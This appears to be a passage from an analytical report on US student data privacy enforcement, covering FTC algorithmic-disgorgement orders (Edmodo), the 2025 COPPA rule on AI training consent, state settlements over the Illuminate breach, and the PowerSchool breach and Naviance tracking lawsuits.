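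The FTC told the court that the settlement would deter others. A suspended penalty can't deter much, but the order gave other vendors' lawyers a detailed list of what the agency wanted. Loeb & Loeb's *What EdTech Companies Can Learn From the FTC'S Action Against Edmodo* treats the order as a signal to the whole industry. Companies that can afford COPPA penalties do have to pay them. A court has approved a $10 million settlement with Disney, and in August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million, as reported in CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*.

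### Destroying the model as well as the data

If a company trains a model on children's quiz answers that it collected illegally, and a regulator makes it delete only the answers, the company can keep selling the model. Model deletion, which lawyers also call algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to prevent this. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, as an FTC commissioner, argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) reports that she based the remedy on the FTC's general power to order relief that fits the violation.

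The FTC first used algorithmic disgorgement in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken data from Facebook users. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, to destroy facial recognition algorithms within 90 days. The first COPPA case to include the remedy concerned Kurbo, a health app for children owned by the company formerly called Weight Watchers, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. After Edmodo, the FTC used the remedy in December 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

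The order requires Edmodo to destroy "Affected Work Product", which includes any model or algorithm that Edmodo developed "in whole or in part" with personal information collected from children through its platform without valid consent. On that wording, Edmodo would have to destroy a model trained on data from a million children even if it lacked valid consent for only one of them. Because the whole model would be destroyed, Edmodo would not need to work out whether that child's data could be removed from it.

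In other respects the term is narrow. Edmodo's order covers only models and algorithms, while the Cambridge Analytica order, quoted by Locke Lord (2024), covered "any information or work product", which could include a report or a mailing list. Edmodo's order also binds only the company and those acting with it, so an advertising network that had built a model from pupils' IP addresses could probably have kept it.

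In its complaint, the FTC does not accuse Edmodo of training any model, so Edmodo may have had none to delete under the order. The case is therefore better evidence that the FTC will ask a school vendor to delete models than that deletion works as a remedy.

### Who checks that the model is gone?

The FTC relies mainly on Edmodo's sworn statements to check compliance. It can also demand documents, take depositions, interview willing employees and send investigators posing as customers. The order does not require an outside technical audit, or specifically require a list of the company's models and the data used to build each one. Without such a list, an investigator would find it hard to disprove a false statement.

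Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted its models. Mintz cites this as proof that the orders lead companies to destroy algorithms, but the deletion is self-reported. It is not publicly known whether Edmodo filed its statements, and the FTC's case page still listed the case as "pending" when last checked.

In 2026, a company reported deleting models without being ordered to. The dating site OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. The FTC's settlement with OkCupid in March 2026 did not require anyone to delete anything. On April 7, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. It later told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says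 it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). This was about twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, and again the evidence is the company's statement.

Companies can also try to have an order lifted. According to the FTC's list of privacy announcements, the agency refused such a request from the head of SpyFone, a phone-monitoring app, and sought public comment on one from X Corp. about an order concerning Twitter. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against TikTok.

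### The 2025 COPPA rule and AI training

The FTC amended the COPPA rule in April 2025. The changes took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. Some of the changes extend requirements from Edmodo's order to all companies the rule covers. These companies may not keep children's data indefinitely, and each must publish a written policy giving its reasons for keeping the data and a time for deleting it. Unlike Edmodo's order, the rule sets no one-year limit.

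A company must now also get separate consent from a parent before it discloses a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC wrote that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. If a parent refuses, the company must still let the child use the service. As Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) shows, the statement about AI is in the FTC's commentary, not in the rule itself, so a company could more easily contest it in court.

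The statement applies only to disclosures. If the ten-year-old's arithmetic app sends her long division to an AI company that writes a hint, the disclosure is part of the service, so the new consent requirement doesn't apply. If the AI company also keeps her work to train its own models, the requirement applies. But if the app's maker trains its own model on her answers, it discloses nothing to a third party, so only the ordinary rules on notice and consent apply. The FTC accepted that a company may collect children's data to improve its service if it says so in its notice.

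### Who may consent for a child at school

In January 2024 the FTC proposed writing the school's power to consent into the COPPA rule, with definitions of a school and of an authorised educational purpose. It dropped the proposal in 2025 because the Education Department had said it planned to change the FERPA regulations, and the FTC did not want the two sets of rules to conflict. The FTC chose to wait even though the Education Department was moving slowly and had been telling its auditors since at least 2022 that it was preparing a FERPA rule.

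In the meantime, the FTC said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. A school may therefore consent for a pupil under 13, but only to educational uses. For other uses, the school can pass the company's request on to parents, provided the company explains what it needs and checks the answers. Edmodo no longer has that option. Unlike Edmodo's order, the guidance does not require a written agreement. It also does not address whether improving a commercial AI model can count as education.

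### Enforcement since Edmodo

The FTC has become less willing to order model deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, point out that the Disney settlement did not require deletion either, even though it was a children's privacy case. Meador said a remedy has to solve the problem. That is a fair test, but a company that keeps a model built on illegally collected data still benefits from breaking the law.

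Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* describes a wider change at the FTC, which has paid less attention to the use of personal data for training models and more to exaggerated claims about AI and the protection of minors who use it. The agency has continued to act on school software. In June 2026 it finalized an order requiring Illuminate, whose data breach affected 10.1 million students, to improve its security and limit how long it keeps data, according to GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026). That case concerned stolen records, and the FTC is not known to have brought one against a school vendor for training AI on pupils' data.

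## State laws and the Illuminate Education breach

California, Connecticut and New York made Illuminate Education pay $5.1 million over its data breach, seven months before the FTC finalized its own order against the company over the same breach. The states used student privacy laws that their legislatures had passed during or after the dispute over inBloom. Unlike FERPA, these laws put duties on the vendor and let a state fine it. The case was the first that a California attorney general had brought under that state's law, which the governor had signed eleven years earlier.

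### Duties in the statute, duties in the contract

California's governor signed the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act on September 29, 2014, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1177* (2014). The act took effect on January 1, 2016, and the state now calls it the K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act, or KOPIPA. It applies to companies that design and market an online service for schools and know that schools are its main users. According to Eduverse's legal reference page, *Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA)*, these companies may not sell pupils' data, use it to target advertising, or build profiles for purposes unrelated to school. They must also keep the data reasonably secure and delete it when the school asks.

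These duties come from the statute, so a company owes them even to a class whose teacher signed up on their own. But KOPIPA has no penalty of its own. The attorney general enforces it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats breaking another statute as an unlawful business practice and allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Parents could not sue under KOPIPA itself.

New York's legislature passed Education Law 2-d in the same 2014 budget that stopped the state's transfers to inBloom. Under the law, anyone who receives student data through a written agreement with a school, a district or the state education department is a "third-party contractor", and the agreement must reflect the contractor's duties. The contractor must follow the district's privacy policy, limit which of its staff can see the data, encrypt it, and report a breach without unreasonable delay. It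 may not sell the data or use it for marketing even if a parent agrees, as Goodwin Procter's *College Board Settles For $750,000 Penalty For Sharing And Selling Student Data* (2024) explains. The attorney general and the state education department enforce the law together.

Connecticut's Student Data Privacy Law dates from 2016, with amendments in 2017 and 2018, and combines the two approaches. It requires vendors to meet industry security standards regardless of their contract terms, and it regulates what those contracts contain. The attorney general enforces it.

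### A contract that districts can share

Laws like New York's require every district to get suitable terms from every vendor, and the vendor often has more lawyers than the district. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of school systems, state agencies and companies, published the first version of the National Data Privacy Agreement in 2020 to reduce this work. It has a common text and an annex for each state's own requirements. When the Future of Privacy Forum retired the Student Privacy Pledge, it suggested the agreement as one of the substitutes.

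If a district signs the 2020 version with the maker of the arithmetic app, the company may use pupils' data only to provide the service. The district can inspect the company's security once a year, order it to delete the data within 60 days, and expect a report within 72 hours of a confirmed breach. The company can also sign a "general offer", which lets any other district in the state adopt the same terms by adding its own signature, so a small district can get the terms that a larger one negotiated.

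Only a district that has signed the agreement can enforce it, mainly by ending the contract or suing. Few districts have staff who could usefully inspect a company's cloud account. The 2020 text also lets the company use de-identified data to develop its own products, the same gap that FERPA leaves. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California advocacy group, argues for writing more of the protection into law, so that a pupil's privacy doesn't depend on someone noticing a bad clause.

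### An old key to the database

Illuminate's software recorded attendance and grades, screened pupils for learning disabilities and tracked their behaviour. The company said that more than 17 million students relied on it, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. In January 2020 a security firm hired by Illuminate gave the company an overall grade of C. The firm found many inactive user accounts and passwords set never to expire, and rated the danger "High", meaning on its scale that an attack was highly likely. It reported the same weaknesses in February 2021. Illuminate did not fully follow the firm's advice until after the breach.

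On December 27, 2021, intruders began trying stolen access keys, the paired codes that open a company's account with Amazon's cloud service. They tried five, and the last one worked the next day. It belonged to a former employee with administrator rights. The California Attorney General says this person left in 2017 and the FTC says April 2018, so either way Illuminate had left the key working for more than three years. Nobody has established how the intruders got the keys. Three of the five had at some point been written into Illuminate's source code, according to the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the state's signed settlement with the company.

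The intruders used the key to create a new account that bypassed the second login check, and then copied 787 database backups. Illuminate had not encrypted the backups, which it kept in the same part of its network as the live databases. An Amazon monitoring tool flagged 44 suspicious events between December 27 and January 2, but it was not set up to alert anyone, and nobody read its findings. On January 8, 2022, the intruders started deleting files and several Illuminate websites went down. Staff then noticed the intrusion and shut the intruders out within hours.

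The stolen files covered 10.1 million students. They included names and birth dates and, for some students, race, disability, disciplinary incidents, or homeless or foster care status. California found codes that revealed medical conditions, such as one for traumatic brain injury. Illuminate paid a ransom of undisclosed size but did not get all the data back and cannot show that the intruders destroyed their copies.

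Illuminate should already have deleted some of these records. One New York district was no longer a customer, and its data dated from about 2011 to 2013. An Illinois district had never used the product. Illuminate had no policy on deleting data until March 2022, although by 2021 it knew that it was keeping records its contracts required it to destroy. Deleting those records would have protected the pupils even against an intruder able to get past stronger security.

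### How long schools waited

Illuminate's procedure allowed 72 hours to tell schools about a breach, although some of its contracts required notice within 24 or 48 hours. Illuminate told New York schools between March 25 and April 5, 2022, 76 to 87 days after it found the intruders. The family that filed the *Cranor v Illuminate Education complaint* (2022), a proposed class action, received a letter dated April 29. Other notices went out as late as July.

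Illuminate's first count was also too low. The company initially told New York that the breach affected about 1.1 million current and former students in more than 500 schools. Renaissance Learning, which bought Illuminate in April 2022, found in 2023 that the analysis was incomplete, and the total rose to 1.7 million students in about 750 schools. New York dates the second round of notices to September 2023. The FTC dates it to October and counts nearly 387,000 newly identified students, fewer than the difference between New York's two totals. By either date, some families learned more than a year and a half late that their children's records had been stolen.

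Illuminate could have told districts about the intrusion in January, even if it reasonably needed more time to work out which pupils' data had been taken. Identifying the pupils took so long partly because the company did not have a full inventory of the student data it held until after the FTC began investigating.

### About a dollar a pupil

The three attorneys general announced their settlements on November 6, 2025, three years and ten months after Illuminate discovered the breach. WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, identifies them as the first enforcement actions under the California and Connecticut laws and the second major one under New York's. California's law had been in force for nearly ten years, during which the federal government, not the state, sued Edmodo, a California company.

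The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025) gives the number of pupils affected and the payment for each state, which together give the payment per pupil.

| State | Pupils affected | Payment | Payment per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3,000,000 | $3,250,000 | $1.08 |
| New York | 1,700,000 | $1,700,000 | $1.00 |
| Connecticut | 28,610 | $150,000 | $5.24 |
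| All three | 4,728,610 | $5,100,000 | $1.08 |

California's per-pupil figure depends on which pupils are counted. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that more than 434,000 of the 3 million had sensitive information stolen, and counting only those pupils, the figure would be about $7.50 each. Under the Unfair Competition Law, one violation per affected pupil would have come to $7.5 billion, so the statutory maximum was never a realistic guide. The money went to the states rather than the pupils, but Illuminate did offer affected pupils 12 months of identity monitoring, and the New York settlement extends that offer to districts that had not received it.

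California also argued that Illuminate counted as a provider of health care under the state's medical confidentiality law, because schools used its software to store the reasons for a pupil's accommodations. That argument could matter to other vendors, but the parties settled, so no court decided whether it is right.

The settlements also regulate how Illuminate runs its systems. In California, it must end departing employees' access within 24 hours, check at least quarterly that it has done so, and store backups away from live databases. It must also pay for yearly outside assessments and send them to the attorney general, who keeps them confidential. In New York, its standard contracts must provide for deleting a district's data within 90 days of the contract's end, with more time allowed for backups and student information systems. Districts may agree to waive that term. Connecticut required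 Illuminate to review all its contracts with the state's districts and make them comply with the law.

### The FTC's order, without a fine

The FTC announced its own case on December 1, 2025. It charged Illuminate with two counts of deception over its promises and with unfairness for failing to protect the data. It listed possible injuries including fraud, the time parents spent monitoring their children's credit, and harm to a student's prospects if a disability or diagnosis became known.

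The FTC's final order, dated June 5, 2026, contains no fine. An anonymous commenter had objected to the lack of a monetary consequence, and the FTC replied that it has no power to seek civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. If Illuminate breaks the order, the agency can seek more than $50,000 per violation. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, called the remedy "light-touch" and contrasted it with the states' approach.

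The FTC's *Decision and Order* gave Illuminate 90 days to delete data it doesn't reasonably need for its contracts and to publish a schedule for deleting the rest. Illuminate must encrypt its student databases and require a second login check that resists phishing. An outside assessor must review its security at the start and every two years for ten years, and may not rely mainly on what Illuminate's managers say. The earlier Edmodo order did not require an outside audit.

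Public comments made the order somewhat stricter. The draft let Illuminate keep data "in connection with" its services, a phrase that the privacy group EPIC thought could cover almost anything. The final text requires that retention be "reasonably necessary" and also limits what Illuminate may collect. EPIC welcomed the change in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026). But a district can still instruct Illuminate to keep data, which EPIC had also opposed, and the deletion rules do not apply to de-identified data.

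### Forty laws and one old key

A vendor that sells nationwide has to satisfy more than forty state laws, which differ in whom they cover and what they require. California requires "reasonable" security, while New York requires encryption. The Illuminate case suggests that these differences matter less for security than their number implies. An old key, unread warnings and unencrypted backups broke the laws of three states at once, and a single security programme could meet most of what the settlements require. The differences probably matter more for how a company uses data. COPPA has no equivalent to New York's ban on marketing, which parents cannot waive.

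The patchwork of state laws is harder on pupils. By the FTC's count, about 5.4 million of those affected lived outside the three states that settled. Their own states received no money from the settlements, and the FTC's order gave these pupils better security for any data Illuminate still held.

Small vendors have a fairer complaint about cost. Annual penetration tests and outside assessments take a much larger share of a two-person company's income than of a large company's, though good figures on this are hard to find. But the state laws only partly require those measures, and the long lists in the Illuminate settlements apply only to Illuminate. According to the FTC, the company could have fixed each failure with "readily available and relatively low-cost security measures" (Federal Register, 2025). Disabling a key when an employee leaves costs almost nothing. Still, Illuminate was a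 large company, so its case is weak evidence about how the laws apply to small ones.

It is also hard to say how much KOPIPA, California's student privacy law, added. The attorney general also cited a general state law requiring businesses to secure personal information, so he could probably have won a similar settlement without KOPIPA. The case for New York's law is stronger. Illuminate promised New York districts encryption because Education Law 2-d required it to, and the FTC later cited those contracts as evidence in its federal deception case. FERPA did not provide comparable evidence.

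### Acting before the breach

The C grade in January 2020 was the best chance to prevent the theft, but no state official saw the grade. None of the three laws led a regulator to inspect Illuminate before the breach. California's attorney general now receives yearly reports that would have been far more useful in 2020, and they cover only one company, which has already lost its data. It is difficult to enforce a data security duty before a breach because outsiders usually can't see poor security until someone exploits it.

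The same laws can work earlier when an organization misuses data openly. New York's first major case under Education Law 2-d, against the College Board in February 2024, involved no breach. The College Board had a state contract to give exams during the school day. While pupils sat them, it asked for details such as their grades, religious activities and parents' income, and it licensed pupils' data to colleges for recruiting. It stopped this collection in the fall of 2023, after the education department raised concerns, and settled a few months later. The FTC would have had difficulty bringing the case because the College Board is a nonprofit.

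Both kinds of case still depend on an official deciding to act. Families had sued Illuminate themselves, but related headlines under Dissent's *Attorney General James and Multistate Coalition Secure $5.1 Million from Illuminate Education* (2025) on DataBreaches.net show that the company had won dismissals at least twice. In September 2026 California changed its own law so that enforcement no longer depends only on officials. CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026) records the enactment of a bill amending KOPIPA. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill lets pupils and parents sue vendors, including in class actions, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A fix helps a parent who discovers an improper use of data more than one whose child's records an intruder has already copied.

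The act also sets "hard limits" on using student data to train AI, according to *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law*, published by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which sponsored the act. The California Assembly's privacy committee had described an amendment under which vendors and the companies they use could train generative AI only on de-identified data. This would settle, in California, a question that the Edmodo order left open, although much would depend on how strictly a court reads "de-identified". The changes take effect on July 1, 2027, according to *AB 1159* (2026) by the bill tracker GovBuddy.

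## The PowerSchool breach and the Naviance tracking lawsuit

California families cannot use their new right to sue vendors until July 2027, but families in many states are already suing PowerSchool under laws not written with schools in mind. PowerSchool, a California company, sells cloud software in which schools keep enrolment, marks and other records. In December 2024 an intruder stole records on about 62 million students from the company. A Chicago student had already sued PowerSchool in 2023 for letting another firm record what pupils did on Naviance, its college-planning site. PowerSchool agreed to settle the Naviance case in January 2026, but the lawsuits over the theft were still pending late that year.

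### A contractor's login

The intruder signed in with the account of an employee of Movate, an outside contractor, according to *In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC Customer Security Breach*, a case summary by Labaton Keller Sucharow, a law firm that represents the victims. PowerSchool has acknowledged that it did not have multi-factor authentication in place, Smalley reported in *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers*. The Texas Attorney General's Office says the account gave the intruder administrative access and that large amounts of unencrypted data went to a foreign server.

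The files contained names, addresses, Social Security numbers, medical details and special-education records. The Record's *PowerSchool, Chicago Public Schools to settle student data privacy lawsuit* also lists disciplinary notes, mental health details and parents' restraining orders. Some files gave pupils' bus stops, which Texas officials said could help someone find a particular child.

PowerSchool learned of the theft only when the thieves contacted it and demanded a ransom, according to the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow. It paid, but the thieves kept the data and went on to extort several school districts. The law firm identifies the thieves as a criminal group called ShinyHunters. A Massachusetts college student pleaded guilty to the hack in 2025.

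Illuminate had also paid a ransom and could not show that the intruders had destroyed their copies of the data. PowerSchool's payment had a worse result, because the districts themselves then faced demands over data they had entrusted to the company.

### More students than the schools were teaching

The intruder took data on an estimated 62.4 million students and 9.5 million teachers from about 6,500 of PowerSchool's 18,000 customers, though court documents cited by K-12 Dive put the total at 50 million students and teachers.

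American public schools teach about 50 million students at a time. If the higher figure is right, the databases of just over a third of PowerSchool's customers together held records on more students than that, so many of the records must have belonged to people who had already left. A school has good reason to keep a transcript for decades, since a former student may need it for a job. It is much harder to justify keeping a disciplinary note or a bus stop alongside it in a system that a contractor can reach with a password.

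inBloom was supposed to cover 11 million pupils. The PowerSchool theft involved more than five times as many students, whose records the company had collected one contract at a time. Parents who feared that one intrusion into inBloom could expose children in several states had identified a real danger, but closing inBloom did not remove it.

### Texas and the fifty class actions

Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025 over the theft of data on more than 880,000 of the state's pupils and teachers. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, used two state laws: the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which is a general consumer law, and a law that requires businesses to protect people against identity theft. PowerSchool had advertised "the highest security standards" and "state-of-the-art protections", and Paxton argued that this misled its customers.

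To win on deception, the state must show that those phrases meant something definite. A company can usually defend "the highest security standards" as sales talk that no buyer would take literally. The FTC had an easier case against Illuminate, which promised in contracts to encrypt data and then did not. Still, "state-of-the-art protections" is hard to reconcile with a login that lacked a second check, which many email services offer for free. The identity theft claim does not depend on the advertising, because it concerns whether PowerSchool took reasonable care of the data.

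Individuals also filed more than fifty class actions. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which makes sense when each person's loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A federal panel sent all these suits to one judge, Roger Benitez in southern California. One group of plaintiffs, which includes students, parents, teachers and teachers' unions, is suing PowerSchool, Movate and Bain Capital, the private equity firm that bought a majority of PowerSchool in 2024.

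The plaintiffs allege that Bain, before and just after buying PowerSchool, directed the company to move security and engineering work offshore to contractors with weak protections, including Movate. If they prove it, an owner could have to pay for decisions that weakened a vendor's security. The order against Edmodo did not address that kind of owner liability.

On March 18, 2026, Benitez refused to dismiss the main claims against PowerSchool and Bain, including negligence, deceit by PowerSchool, and the claim that Bain aided and abetted PowerSchool's conduct. A claim against PowerSchool under California's medical confidentiality law also survived, though the Illuminate settlement had left open whether that law covers school software.

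This ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so it did not decide who was right. Hagens Berman's *PowerSchool Data Breach Class-Action Lawsuit* (2025), a page from a firm that also represents plaintiffs, still listed the litigation as active when it was updated on October 23, 2026.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to connect the theft to a loss. In a negligence case, they must prove that PowerSchool owed them a duty of care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure harmed them. The missing multi-factor authentication helps them show the failure. But a student who finds a fraudulent charge on her account must show that the thief got her details from PowerSchool rather than from one of the many other companies that have lost them. Most victims may have suffered no fraud so far,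 though their Social Security numbers will stay useful to criminals for decades. Labaton Keller Sucharow cites the time people spend checking their credit and the threat of identity theft, but courts differ over how much these injuries count.

Doug Levin, director of K12 SIX, a nonprofit that helps schools defend against cyberattacks, told K-12 Dive that fewer cases over school cybersecurity have succeeded than cases over student privacy. The lawsuit by PowerSchool's former shareholders has moved faster than those by its students. The shareholders sued in March 2025, arguing that the buyer had advantages denied to other bidders and that minority shareholders had no vote on the sale. By May 2026 they had a $26.5 million settlement, according to Kessler Topaz's *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. (Vista Equity Partners Management)*, and a court hearing on it was set for November 9.

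### Recording clicks on a college-planning site

Naviance helps students explore careers, research colleges and communicate with schools and institutions. Hobsons sold it to Chicago Public Schools in 2015, and PowerSchool later bought the product. The district required its students to use Naviance, where they supplied their names, birth dates, addresses, marks and test scores, and answered surveys about their strengths and interests.

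PowerSchool had built code from Heap, an analytics company, into the site. Heap's product records what visitors do once a website's operator installs it. A student known only as Q.J. filed the lawsuit in August 2023, and it listed "every click, swipe, tap, pageview and fill" as what the product records, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Developers use such tools to find out which buttons people miss. A pupil filling in a form about her college plans would have had no reason to expect that a company she had never heard of was receiving what she typed.

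Q.J. sued PowerSchool, Hobsons, Heap and the Chicago school board, all of which denied breaking any law. PowerSchool told K-12 Dive that schools own their data, and that it does not sell student data or share it beyond what the district, parent or student has authorised. inBloom had given its critics much the same answer. That answer is adequate for a student only if her district knew what the tracking code was doing.

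### Why a wiretap law

Q.J. could not sue under FERPA because the Supreme Court had ruled that individuals cannot enforce its privacy provision in court. COPPA gives families no right to sue either, and it covers only children under 13, while most pupils planning for college are older. Q.J.'s lawyer needed a law that applied to companies and that a private person could enforce.

The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which extended wiretap rules from telephone calls to electronic messages, met both conditions. It makes a person liable for intentionally intercepting a communication or getting someone else to intercept it. A court may award each victim $10,000 without proof of financial loss. For 10 million Naviance users, that would be $100 billion. No court would award that much, but the threat gives a defendant a strong reason to settle. Q.J. added claims under state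 eavesdropping laws in California and Illinois, a federal law on stored messages and the Illinois law on school records.

A wiretap plaintiff therefore does not have to trace a stolen identity, because the interception itself is the wrong. She must prove that someone deliberately captured the contents of a communication, and must then deal with an exception that lets a party to a conversation record it unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. PowerSchool argued that it was a party because pupils were communicating with Naviance. It also argued that private plaintiffs cannot sue a company merely for getting someone else to intercept communications.

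Judge Jorge Alonso rejected both arguments in August 2025 and let the wiretap claim go ahead. He also allowed the breach of contract and California privacy law claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025). He dismissed only the constitutional claims, which treated the tracking as an unreasonable search.

Other judges have read the party exception differently. In October 2025 a federal court in Michigan threw out a wiretap claim against Mentavi, an online mental health service accused of disclosing patients' communications, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the company had acquired the communications in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong (Bloomberg Government, *Mentavi Defeats Wiretap Claim in Suit Over Meta Data Disclosure*, 2025). The defence lawyers Maatman, Donoho and colleagues (2025), in *Illinois Federal Courts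 Allow Adtech And Edtech ECPA Claims To Proceed*, described the Naviance ruling as deepening a split among the courts. A student with the same complaint about a different app could therefore lose because she sued in another state.

Wiretap law also fits the problem awkwardly. Q.J.'s case depended on a second company receiving the pupils' words. If PowerSchool had recorded the same clicks with its own code, it would have had a much stronger defence under the party exception, even though it would have watched the pupils just as closely. The FTC's 2025 comments on COPPA and AI training leave a similar gap for a company that trains its own model.

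### How the analytics company got out, and came back

Heap was dismissed from the Chicago case on jurisdictional grounds that other subprocessors could also use. A federal court in Illinois can judge an out-of-state company only if the company has deliberately dealt with the state. Heap's senior vice president of engineering swore that its customers install the code, that the process is automatic, and that Heap has no control over where a customer's users live. Judge Alonso found any link to Illinois "merely fortuitous" and did not decide whether Heap had done anything wrong.

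Three weeks later Q.J.'s lawyers sued Heap again in New York on behalf of another student. Heap then joined the settlement talks, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026). An AI company whose model runs inside a school app could raise the same objection, and a family would then need a lawyer willing to sue again elsewhere.

The lawsuit let Q.J. legally compel the disclosure of information, which the Future of Privacy Forum could not do. The Forum removed PowerSchool from the Student Privacy Pledge in early 2025, after the company did not supply information the Forum had requested about the breach, but it could not make the company answer. Q.J.'s lawyers could demand documents under court supervision, and the defendants handed over more than 503,000 pages. The lawyers also questioned three former PowerSchool employees under oath. They were still asking the judge to make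 PowerSchool produce more when the two sides agreed to terms on January 23, 2026. Because the case ended there, the public learned little of what those pages contained.

### What $17.25 million bought

PowerSchool, Hobsons and the Chicago school board agreed to pay into a $17.25 million fund, The Record reported. The fund covers everyone in the United States who logged into Naviance as a student between August 18, 2021 and January 23, 2026, a group PowerSchool put at more than 10 million people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some families in Lower Merion, Pennsylvania, learned in April that a Chicago student's lawsuit also covered their children.

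An equal split of the fund would give each of them about $1.70. The lawyers may ask for up to 37% of what is left after expenses, which would reduce each share to roughly $1. But only people who file a claim get paid, and the attorney's early estimate was about $50 each, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement*. After the lawyers' maximum fee, the fund could pay $50 to no more than about 217,000 people, so payments that large are possible only if around 98% of those eligible don't claim. People who don't file a claim still lose the right to sue over the tracking unless they formally excluded themselves.

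The settlement's non-monetary terms matter more for the data. The PowerSchool Naviance settlement website lists them in full, and each has a limit.

| Who must act | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool | Use no third-party code in Naviance for two years | Its own committee can allow any code that it judges lawful, and cloud hosts and similar subprocessors are exempt |
| PowerSchool | Tell Heap, Google, Microsoft and the analytics firm Hotjar to delete users' data within ten days | Google, Microsoft and Hotjar did not sign the settlement |
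| Heap | Delete its main copies within ten days and its backups within thirty | Covers data and communications, not models or products built from them |
| Chicago school board | For four years, make vendors that handle student data certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they believe they comply with their contracts | Applies only in Chicago and requires no outside audit |

In effect, the two-year ban leaves approval of the code to a committee that PowerSchool will set up and staff, and nobody outside the company has to agree with its reading of the law. The ban covers Microsoft's analytics tools but exempts its cloud service, Azure, as a subprocessor. That distinction is sensible, because a school may need somewhere to store its data but doesn't need a record of every click. It will be harder to apply to an AI service that both answers a pupil's question and learns from it.

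*$17.25M PowerSchool Settlement Resolves Class Action Over Alleged Interception* (2026), a summary for claimants, says that Google, Microsoft and Hotjar agreed to delete data, but PowerSchool agreed only to instruct them to do so. PowerSchool does not have to ask Gainsight, another analytics supplier, to delete data until it decides to stop using Gainsight's tool. Heap's own promise is firmer and covers backups, where Illuminate had left data that intruders later copied. The Edmodo order went further than any of these terms because it also covered models.

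Chicago's yearly certificate is the most useful of the terms because it applies before anything has gone wrong, and to every vendor under a new contract, not just PowerSchool. The person signing must first investigate with reasonable diligence and could face criminal liability if the certificate is false, whereas a broken privacy policy usually has consequences only for the company. A careless vendor could still sign in good faith, since the certificate states what the vendor reasonably believes and nobody checks its servers.

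PowerSchool must also post a banner on its websites for nine months about the "great importance and value" it places on handling personal data properly, but the banner does not mention the lawsuit.

Alonso gave the deal preliminary approval on February 27, 2026, and later moved the final hearing from June 10 to August 19. The outcome of that hearing has not been reported. The deletion deadlines, the two-year ban and Chicago's certificates all run from final judgment, so it is uncertain whether any of these duties has begun.

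Lawyers are trying similar claims against larger companies. Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims* reports that four public school students in Spokane, Washington, filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in August 2026, alleging that its partnerships with schools let it collect and profit from student data.

### Could a district leave?

The risk of losing customers normally gives a supplier a reason to behave well, but this risk is much smaller for PowerSchool because school districts cannot easily switch. Its student information system holds the attendance, marks and transcripts that a district needs every day. To replace it, a district must move years of records into a new format, retrain its staff, and reconnect every learning app that takes class lists from the old system. This is very hard to do during a school year, so a district that learned of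 the data theft in January 2025 faced at least months more with the same company.

PowerSchool says its customers own their data, but ownership helps them only a little. A district may have the right to remove its records and still be unable to run a school without the software that reads them. Leaving PowerSchool also doesn't recover the copies that thieves already have.

A district may also end up with a supplier it didn't choose. Chicago signed with Hobsons in 2015 and became a PowerSchool customer through an acquisition. Each additional product a district uses from the same company makes it harder to leave completely, since a district that replaces its gradebook may still use Naviance for college counselling.

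PowerSchool's size also protects it. New York could end inBloom by withdrawing because inBloom had almost no other states or districts. PowerSchool has 18,000 customers and would lose little if a small district left, so that district has little leverage to get a better contract or an outside security test. Even Chicago, one of the largest districts in the country, got its yearly certificates through a lawsuit in which it was a defendant. The pupils had even less power, because they had to use Naviance and were not the customer.

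Some districts may still be safer with one big supplier than with their own servers, because a company with 18,000 customers can spread the cost of good security over all of them. That was also the best argument for inBloom. But PowerSchool had the money for multi-factor authentication and did not implement it, and because so many districts relied on the company, one contractor's password exposed pupil data from about 6,500 customers.

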